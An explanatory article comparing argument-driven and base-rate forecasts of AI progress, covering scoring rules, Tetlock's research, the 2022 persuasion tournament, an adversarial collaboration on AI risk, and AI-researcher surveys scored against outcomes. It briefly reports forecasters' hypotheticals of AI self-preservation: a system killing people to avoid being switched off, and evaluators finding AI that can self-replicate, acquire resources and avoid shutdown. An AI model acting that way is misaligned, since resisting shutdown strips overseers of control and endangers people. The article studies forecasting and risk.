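# Track records of argument-driven and base-rate forecasters on AI progress

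## What is an argument-driven forecast, what is a base-rate forecast, and how are they scored?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what AI systems will be able to do, usually with a date and a probability. Since about 2016, researchers have collected many of them through surveys, forecasting websites, tournaments and public bets. Enough of the dates have now passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

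An argument-driven forecast rests mainly on an explicit causal case about the question, such as what more computing power will make possible. A base-rate forecast starts from how often comparable things have happened, or from the assumption that things will stay as they are, and adjusts only a little for the details of the case. The frequency is called the base rate, and the past cases it is drawn from are called the reference class. The choice between the two styles also matters for questions that haven't resolved yet, because the most alarming claims about AI concern unprecedented events, which have no obvious base rate.

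### One question, two answers

One example is the question "Will an AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025?", as it stood in early 2022. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. A gold medal usually takes about five complete solutions, though in some years four are enough.

A base-rate forecaster begins by looking for comparable cases, such as well-known challenges that AI researchers had set themselves and that no existing program was close to meeting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster finds forty of these, and that researchers met three of them within four years. The base rate is 3 in 40, or 7.5%. The forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. OpenAI had just published a program that could solve a couple of past Olympiad problems, which might justify raising the forecast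 to 10% but hardly to 40%.

Most of the potential error comes from the choice of reference class, and the method doesn't determine which class is right. A forecaster who counted only contests in which large companies had invested heavily might well get a higher figure, while one who counted past Olympiads at which a machine had won gold would get zero.

An argument-driven answer appears in the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the post in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recorded a bet on this question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. The commenter was a former Olympiad silver medallist who had sat on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics. The reasoning went in steps:

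- Olympiad geometry problems turn into systems of polynomial equations, which existing software could probably solve. In a paper with two geometry problems, that is 14 points.
- Gold then needs the easiest combinatorics problem. Recent progress by programs that write code made the commenter more than 50% confident that a machine could manage this by 2024.
- It also needs a medium-hard problem in algebra or number theory (both, in a year when contestants find them easy). Some of these yield to mechanical methods, and several papers from the previous ten years contained one. On the 2015 paper a purpose-built program might have scored 35 of the 42 points with no hope of solving the hardest problem.

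The commenter did not give a final probability. A reader who put 90% on the geometry, 50% on the combinatorics given the geometry, and 50% on a suitable last problem appearing in at least one of the four contests would multiply these to get about 22%. This calculation uses past papers only as evidence about one step. The result also depends on the list of steps being complete, and a forecaster can easily leave one out, such as whether any laboratory would make a serious attempt.

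Either style can produce a high or a low forecast. An argument led Christiano to a low number. He accepted a good part of the commenter's reasoning, but expected that in a typical year some of the necessary problems would still be too hard for a machine. If the best score on some test has risen in nine of the last ten years, a base-rate forecaster will give another rise a probability of about 90%.

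### Inside views, outside views and trend lines

Psychologists use the related terms "inside view" and "outside view", which Daniel Kahneman coined with Amos Tversky and developed with Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). In that paper, the inside view "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". The outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and uses the statistics of a class of similar cases.

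The standard illustration comes from Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After a year the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down how long the finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

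Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and does not offer it as evidence. He argues more generally that an outside view shows roughly where the answer lies *if* the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. The forecaster then uses the base rate as an anchor and adjusts it for what is special about the case.

Some fields have real reference classes. In *The outside view*, the behavioural economist Jason Collins describes Bent Flyvbjerg's database of major projects, which planners have used to correct cost estimates for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. Forecasts of demand for rail projects are typically 51% too high, so a planner with a new rail forecast knows both the direction and the usual size of the error. There is no comparable database for forecasting a machine's first Olympiad gold. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo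 credits Yudkowsky with the point that people often call analogies reference-class forecasting. A reference class should have a larger sample and a much closer resemblance than an analogy.

Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people had come to use "outside view" for almost anything, including deference to experts and the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. He listed the things people called outside views and, separately, the things they called inside views. The outside list included trend extrapolation (extending a measured past rate of change into the future), while the inside list included trend extrapolation with a reason for choosing that particular trend.

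Trend extrapolation is hard to classify because it has features of both kinds of forecast. It resembles a base-rate forecast in that a person can extend a line without knowing why it slopes upwards. But the forecaster has to decide what to plot and over which years, and has to believe that whatever has driven the trend will continue to drive it. Those decisions usually rest on a causal argument. Kahneman's textbook team also extrapolated a trend, projecting from the time its first two chapters had taken. This was the wrong trend to extend, because those chapters were easier than the rest and the team wrote them when its enthusiasm was at its peak.

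Both styles can claim credit when extrapolating a trend gives a good forecast, so it is cleaner to treat trend extrapolation as a separate method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists it separately from expert surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power. On some questions, the method is hardly available. Christiano remarked that machine theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate in 2022, which left the Olympiad question to reference classes and arguments.

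### What Tetlock found about political forecasters

The case for using base rates by default came mostly from political forecasting. Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to forecast political and economic events, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Each expert rated three possible outcomes on a scale of 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). The outcomes might be that a government would lose strength, hold its position or gain strength at the next election, or that growth would fall below, inside or above a certain band.

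Some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions. Dan Gardner and Tetlock reported in their lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than crude rules that always predicted more of the same. Better experts differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. The worse ones, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs" after Isaiah Berlin, applied one big idea everywhere and were unusually sure of themselves. The better ones, whom he called "foxes", drew on many sources and tools and often said "maybe". Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference.

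*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces the book's scores for people and formulas on a single scale, with the average expert at zero and higher scores better:

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past, "expansive" version | −0.045 |
| Base rates from the recent past, "restrictive" version | −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
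| Average expert | 0.000 |
| Base rates from the forecast period itself | 0.000 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extrapolation of each case, aggressive version | 0.025 |
| Extrapolation of each case, cautious version | 0.035 |
| Statistical time-series models | 0.070 |

Base rates did not beat the experts in Tetlock's table, though people often cite his study as showing that they did. Formulas that repeated the frequencies of the recent past did worse than random guessing. The formula that used base rates from the forecast period matched the experts, but no real forecaster could have used it, because it relied on events that had not yet happened. The difference between those rows suggests that frequencies shifted from one period to the next. The rules that beat the experts extended each case's own recent trend, and time-series models, which are more elaborate versions of the same idea, did best.

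Hedgehogs did worse when they forecast in their own specialism than when they forecast outside it. When Tetlock had foxes work through alternative scenarios before forecasting, their scores fell, apparently because they gave too much weight to unlikely stories. Both findings suggest that a vivid causal story can make forecasts less accurate, though a hedgehog is not quite the same as an argument-driven forecaster, who may weigh several arguments and arrive at a probability of 20%.

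Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts in the study were filling in a survey, probably without much thought and with little at stake, and that the questions left out the silly options that would have let the experts show their knowledge. He still thinks the extrapolation rules are the right benchmark, and the experts did poorly against them.

Tetlock next looked for people who could do better. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament among five teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. They recruited thousands of volunteers online, and each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters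 and put them in teams for the following year. The project also ran a randomised trial of a one-hour training module, which included advice to use the outside view. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that his earlier work had found experts to be seriously overconfident, and that the superforecasting data offered a new perspective on those results by suggesting that forecasting talent can be found and cultivated.

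This is why people started out favouring base rates when they turned to forecasting AI. Specialists had forecast politics badly, and those with one big theory had done worst. Gardner and Tetlock thought that the predictive value of a doctorate or a professorship, beyond careful reading of the news, was "disconcertingly close to zero". Tournament organisers had also found people who forecast well, and had taught the outside view as part of good practice. But all this evidence came from political and economic questions. Most questions in the later tournament were short-run, and the successful formulas in the earlier study followed trends.

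### How to score a probability

A single outcome is not enough to judge whether a 9% forecast was right. Comparing forecasters requires a rule that scores each probability against the outcome, and enough questions for the total scores to be meaningful.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) and is lowest when *q* = *p*.

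The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Here too, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but higher scores (closer to zero) are better. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and a one-bit lead means one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. Differences between forecasters add up across independent questions. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

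The next comparison is between a forecaster who says 2% and one who says 9%. These figures are close to forecasts from a 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance and domain experts (people with professional knowledge of a question's subject) gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log score, event happens | Log score, no event |
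|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | −5.64 bits | −0.03 bits |
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.0081 | −3.47 bits | −0.14 bits |

If the event happens, both forecasters get very poor Brier scores, and the difference between their scores is small compared with the penalty they share. Their log scores differ by about two bits, because the 9% forecaster gave the event 4.5 times as much probability as the other did. An observer who had trusted the two equally, and had no other evidence, should now trust the 9% forecaster 4.5 times as much as the other.

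The two scores measure the size of an error differently because the Brier score depends on differences between probabilities and the log score on ratios. Forecasting 2% when the true probability is 9% adds the same expected Brier penalty as forecasting 57% when the true probability is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds about seven times as much as the second. The ratio is usually what matters to anyone who has to prepare for rare and harmful events.

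A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who said 5% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0475. A forecaster who said 50% for ten events, including those five, and 0% for the rest is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.025. Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. If twenty independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one does, so a single surprise is very weak evidence of poor calibration.

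The table also shows why a run of questions that resolve "no" makes a cautious forecaster look more accurate than they are. The 2% forecaster gains about a tenth of a bit on the 9% forecaster with each "no" and loses 2.17 bits with each "yes", so it takes about twenty "no" answers to make up for one "yes". Christiano calculated a similar imbalance for his bet with Yudkowsky, in which he would lose one bit on a "yes" and gain an eighth of a bit on a "no". In the long run, 9% does better than 2% on both scores if more than roughly one in twenty such events happens, but a tournament may be too short to show this. If 9% is exactly right for each of ten independent questions, there is still a 39% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the 2% forecaster wins on both scores.

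The Forecasting Research Institute says that a rule that always predicted no change scored well in its 2022 tournament partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur. Scores are even less reliable when all the questions are about a single field, because the answers are rarely independent. One unexpected advance can turn several answers to "yes" in the same year, so a cautious forecaster can lose in a few months a lead that took years to build.

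## Do superforecasters and AI experts really stand for the two styles?

Most collections of AI forecasts record probabilities and outcomes, which are all a scoring rule needs, but they rarely include the forecaster's reasoning. Anyone who wants to compare base-rate forecasting with argument-driven forecasting therefore has to compare groups of people, usually superforecasters with AI experts. These groups are plausible stand-ins because the Good Judgment Project taught the outside view and AI researchers know more than most people about what makes systems more capable. But comparing them doesn't show which style is more accurate if the groups reason in much the same way or differ in other respects that affect accuracy.

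### Reasons from the 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, and each team summarised its members' arguments. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar sorted these arguments by whether they favoured early or late dates for advanced AI. Participants also forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn a difficult Atari game. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts.

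Some forecasters who predicted early dates argued from causes, saying that existing methods would be enough given more computing power. Others extended the recent trend of improvement in language models. One team used something close to a base rate, observing that AI researchers had often achieved seemingly impossible goals within a decade or two of setting them.

The case for late dates also mixed the two styles. Several teams cited the poor record of past predictions, which is a base rate. Others argued that training data would run short because most human behaviour hasn't been digitised, or that companies couldn't keep increasing their spending at the recent pace. One team compared AI with driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work.

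One team said it was split between projecting from very recent trends and taking "the long view" of some 75 years of over-optimistic predictions. That comes closest to the division between the two styles, but both sides were extrapolating from the past. Some forecasters also deferred to other people's numbers, including those from the forecasting website Metaculus and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, so their accuracy depends on someone else's method.

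The summaries on AI risk also mix the two styles. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and a common reason for a low forecast was the difficulty of killing people in remote places. This is a causal argument, and it came from the side that supposedly relies on base rates. On the other side, some forecasters reasoned that an AI system might kill people to stop them from switching it off.

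The summaries come from whole teams, so they don't show how superforecasters and experts differed in how often they used each kind of argument. Only nine AI experts answered the question about dates, and only five forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities) existed. Hadshar reports that the spread of the experts' dates for advanced AI grew by 35% during the tournament, while the spread among superforecasters shrank by 38%.

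Many participants may not have been applying any consistent method. In a survey after the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

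### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the tournament's organisers tried to find out why the groups disagreed so strongly about AI risk. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited two camps of eleven people. The "skeptical" camp had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The "concerned" camp had AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, had recommended many of the concerned camp.

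An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The skeptics also read essays arguing for concern and put questions to specialists in AI risk.

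The median skeptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but not mainly because of the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a closing survey, each camp described the other's best arguments much as the other camp did. Failure to converge is also fairly common in adversarial collaborations like this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that the work had changed beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

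The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. The study's median forecasts included these:

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
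| AI solves novel mathematics problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in a year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |

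The skeptics gave AI better odds on novel mathematics than the concerned camp did, and both camps thought it would probably overtake people at most economically valuable thinking this century. They disagreed far more about what would follow, and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. So a forecaster's estimate of AI risk is a poor guide to how well they expect AI to do on a benchmark.

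The most useful crux was the evaluators' question in the table. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake (a skeptic at 0.2%) and Yael (concerned, at 22.9%). If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen. If they found nothing, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Weighting the two outcomes by probability, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

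This is partly because a consistent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, and no question about 2030 can be expected to move them far. The participants may also have missed better cruxes.

### What the two camps disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the dispute came from disagreements that went beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, distrusted arguments with many logical steps, and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The concerned participants gave more weight to theory, and some thought that AI would change the world too radically for base rates to help much. One said in a call that reference classes were "doing less work" here than they usually do in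 forecasting.

This is the best available evidence that the groups do stand for the two styles, but it is the researchers' impression of the discussions rather than a count, and some of what the participants said doesn't fit it neatly. The concerned camp also used a reference class. They argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about that base rate.

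The skeptics often reasoned in steps. They argued that several things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. The former Olympiad medallist's argument about a machine winning gold had the same structure. A concerned participant pointed out that the concerned camp did the reverse, listing the things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. Both camps used a base rate and a causal chain, but they disagreed about which outcome to treat as the default.

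They also differed over whose judgement counted as evidence. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. One of the most informative for the concerned camp was whether five named alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would become less worried, but that answer had no informational value for the median skeptic.

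### Other differences that could affect accuracy

Subject knowledge is the most obvious alternative explanation for a difference in accuracy. An expert may beat a superforecaster on an AI question by knowing what laboratories are already building, whatever method each uses. Knowledge also influences the choice of method. On a question about the price of computing power, one skeptic admitted to working well outside their expertise, and another relied mostly on crude estimates of current trends. People who don't know the details have little choice but to extrapolate from trends. If they prove less accurate than an expert, the trend may still have been a good starting point that needed an informed adjustment.

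The Good Judgment Project selected superforecasters for accuracy, so they may be better at turning vague impressions into probabilities, which would improve their scores under either style. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts performed about equally across 38 questions. This could mean that forecasting style makes no difference, or that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill offset each other.

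The two camps also differed in effort. The median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration worked for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. Extra time can change an answer substantially. One crux was whether AI systems would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the quick round, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When participants later had about an hour to think about the question, the median was 17%, lower than the camp's overall forecast.

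Recruitment is a more serious problem. The adversarial collaboration's organisers chose people for their answers, so if AI turns out more dangerous than most people expect, the concerned camp will look better however its members reasoned. Several members of that camp also had strong public forecasting records, which further blurs the line between the groups. The XPT did not select people by their forecasts, but about 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Experts with no such connection might have given different forecasts.

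General attitudes also affect forecasts. The XPT's experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every extinction risk, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, though the gap was widest for AI. Some people may also expect rapid progress in every technology. They would score well in a field that happened to advance quickly, and observers could easily mistake their optimism for an understanding of the causes. The XPT's questions on climate technology offer a partial check, because someone optimistic about all technology should have been too hopeful there as well.

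Motives may also have played a part. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers think this fits people who look for confirming evidence more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. If so, a forecaster may approach next year's benchmark results differently from extinction by 2100, so a label such as "argument-driven" may fit the same person only some of the time.

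Differences in knowledge, forecasting skill, effort or general optimism, rather than style, could explain a difference in accuracy between the two groups. Chance could also explain it, because only five or nine AI experts answered some of the questions.

### What a clean test would need

One solution is to classify the reasoning directly. Forecasters would write down their reasons before the outcome was known. Readers who knew neither the outcome nor the forecaster's group would then record whether each number started from a base rate, a trend, a causal argument or someone else's forecast. Researchers could compare superforecasters who relied on arguments with superforecasters who relied on base rates, which would remove most of the differences between superforecasters and AI experts. The weakness is that people often settle on a number first and find the reasons afterwards.

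Random assignment avoids this. Researchers would randomly split one pool of forecasters in half, telling one half to start from a reference class and make only small adjustments, and the other to build a causal case. Both halves would get the same questions, information and time. Differences in knowledge and temperament would balance out in a large enough sample. The questions would have to cover several fields, since a test confined to one fast-moving technology would favour whichever method happened to give higher numbers.

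Nobody appears to have run either test on AI progress. The Good Judgment Project's training trial is closest to the second, but its training module combined the outside view with other advice, and most of the questions were about geopolitics. Tetlock's scenario exercise with the foxes also changed the method rather than the people, but it was about politics too.

For AI, the adversarial collaboration has the most promising material, because it includes both forecasts and written reasons from the same people, and most of its questions resolve by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it would like to study whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more accurately. Someone could classify the participants' reasons now, while most of the outcomes are still unknown. But 22 people are too few to separate the effect of a forecasting method from the camps' other differences.

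## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

Surveys of AI researchers have much larger samples than the adversarial collaboration, and the oldest forecasts in the main series are now ten years old. The respondents know the technology but were not chosen for their forecasting skill.

### Predictions before 2016

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a collection of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950. The predicted dates varied widely, and the most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. They reported that they could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts', or from older predictions that had already failed.

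People still cite Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 review for the claim that experts had been no more accurate than the public, as BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a news report on a later survey, does. But the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet column. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at a date, with entries such as "outside view", "causal model" and "expert authority". They had taken "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and they agreed that this was a mistake. So the review doesn't settle whether experts differed from other people. It couldn't have shown much about accuracy anyway, because human-level AI had not arrived and only predictions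 whose dates had passed could be checked.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The survey defined this as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

### The four surveys since 2016

The longest series of surveys began in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied, a response rate of 21%. All had published papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and received 738 replies, a response rate of about 17%. They extended it to six conferences and journals in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,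 2024) reports 2,778 replies to around 20,000 invitations, with a response rate of 15%. The fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its results came out in September 2026.

The wording hardly changed between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Both defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, saying it would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents also gave dates for a few narrower milestones, drawn at random from a list of 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. In 2023, a task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

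The low response rates could have skewed the results if the people who replied had unusual views. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation, which would distort the answers about risk more than the predicted dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and that they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A more representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

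### How to score a median year

Respondents gave three points on a curve instead of a single date. Half of them named the years by which a milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If three people's curves give 80%, 40% and 15% for 2030, the combined forecast for 2030 is 45%. The published median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

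The simplest measure of error is the number of years between that median and the milestone's arrival. This measure doesn't account for the forecaster's confidence. Someone certain of 2024 gets the same error as someone whose median was 2024 but who thought anything from 2018 to 2040 was plausible.

The continuous ranked probability score is a fuller measure that applies the Brier score to every date on the curve. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the milestone arrives by time *t*, and suppose it arrives at time *T*. The penalty is the area under *F*(*t*)² before *T* plus the area under (1 − *F*(*t*))² after *T*. For a forecaster who was certain of one date, the penalty is the number of years between that date and *T*.

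Forecasts of milestones that haven't arrived can still be partly scored. The 2016 curve gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, so that point on the curve has a good Brier score of 0.01, although the median date is still decades away.

Scoring only the milestones that have been achieved will make even a perfectly calibrated group look too cautious, because a milestone with a median date of 2050 can count in 2026 only if it came early. A fairer test uses all milestones whose median dates have passed, whether or not they have been achieved. In the 2016 survey, 20 of the 32 milestones had medians within ten years.

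### Ten milestones

Nobody has officially determined when AI first met each task description. Grace and colleagues kept asking about all the 2016 tasks, even any they thought AI could already do. The arrival dates below are therefore judgements, each based on a well-known system that roughly fits the description.

| Milestone (year of survey) | Median year | What happened | Compared with forecast |
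|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series (2016) | 2020 | Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals in 2019 | 1 year sooner |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee (2016) | 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2025 | More than 3 years later |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person (2016) | 2024 | OpenAI's Whisper came close in 2022 | 2 years sooner |
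| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose robot hardware (2016) | 2024 | No robot could do this by the end of 2025 | More than 1 year later |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games (2016) | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 standard games in 2020 | 5 years sooner |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades (2016) | 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023 | 3 years sooner |
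| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest (2016) | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored the top human on a past paper in 2025 | 25 years sooner |
| Do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply (2016) | 2053 | Not yet | Open |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals (2016) | 2059 | OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers in 2026 | 33 years sooner |
| Solve a problem of Millennium Prize standing (2024) | 2054 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 | 28 years sooner |

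Six of these medians fall in or before 2026. Four of those milestones came one to five years sooner than forecast, and the two that need a robot's hands came later. These are moderate errors for forecasts made up to ten years ahead. A different choice of milestones would change the average, but the contrast between software and robots is striking because the respondents had expected laundry-folding before good transcription.

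The mathematics forecasts were much further off. The description of research mathematics also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself, so a strict judge might not count answers to questions people had already posed. Even so, the results far exceeded what the 2016 respondents expected by now. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) described clever new ideas across the 372 papers, including a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing.

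### The Millennium problem forecast

In 2023 respondents put the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem at about 2050. The problems in question were like the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved one. By December 2024 the median had slipped to about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), even though DeepMind's programs had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July.

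AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the year's prominent results.

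The miss is slightly worse under the survey's own definition of "feasible". If a laboratory solved the problem in September 2026, then by about September 2025, only roughly nine months after the respondents had answered, it was less than a year from being able to solve it.

The forecast that missed by 28 years is probably worse than the research mathematics forecast, which missed by 33, because it was made only 21 months before the milestone was reached. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a milestone the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. A median of 2059, given in mid-2016, then implies about a 15% chance by October 2026, for a log score of −2.7 bits. A median of 2054, given in December 2024, implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026, for a log score of −4.6 bits. The real averaged curves have different shapes, and a minority of respondents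 with early dates could have raised the 4% figure, but a forecast centred on 2054 is unlikely to have given much probability to the milestone arriving so soon.

Other informed people also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Experts on the LEAP panel tended to expect faster progress than the survey respondents did. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

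### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked about complete automation in two ways. Most respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and a smaller group for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

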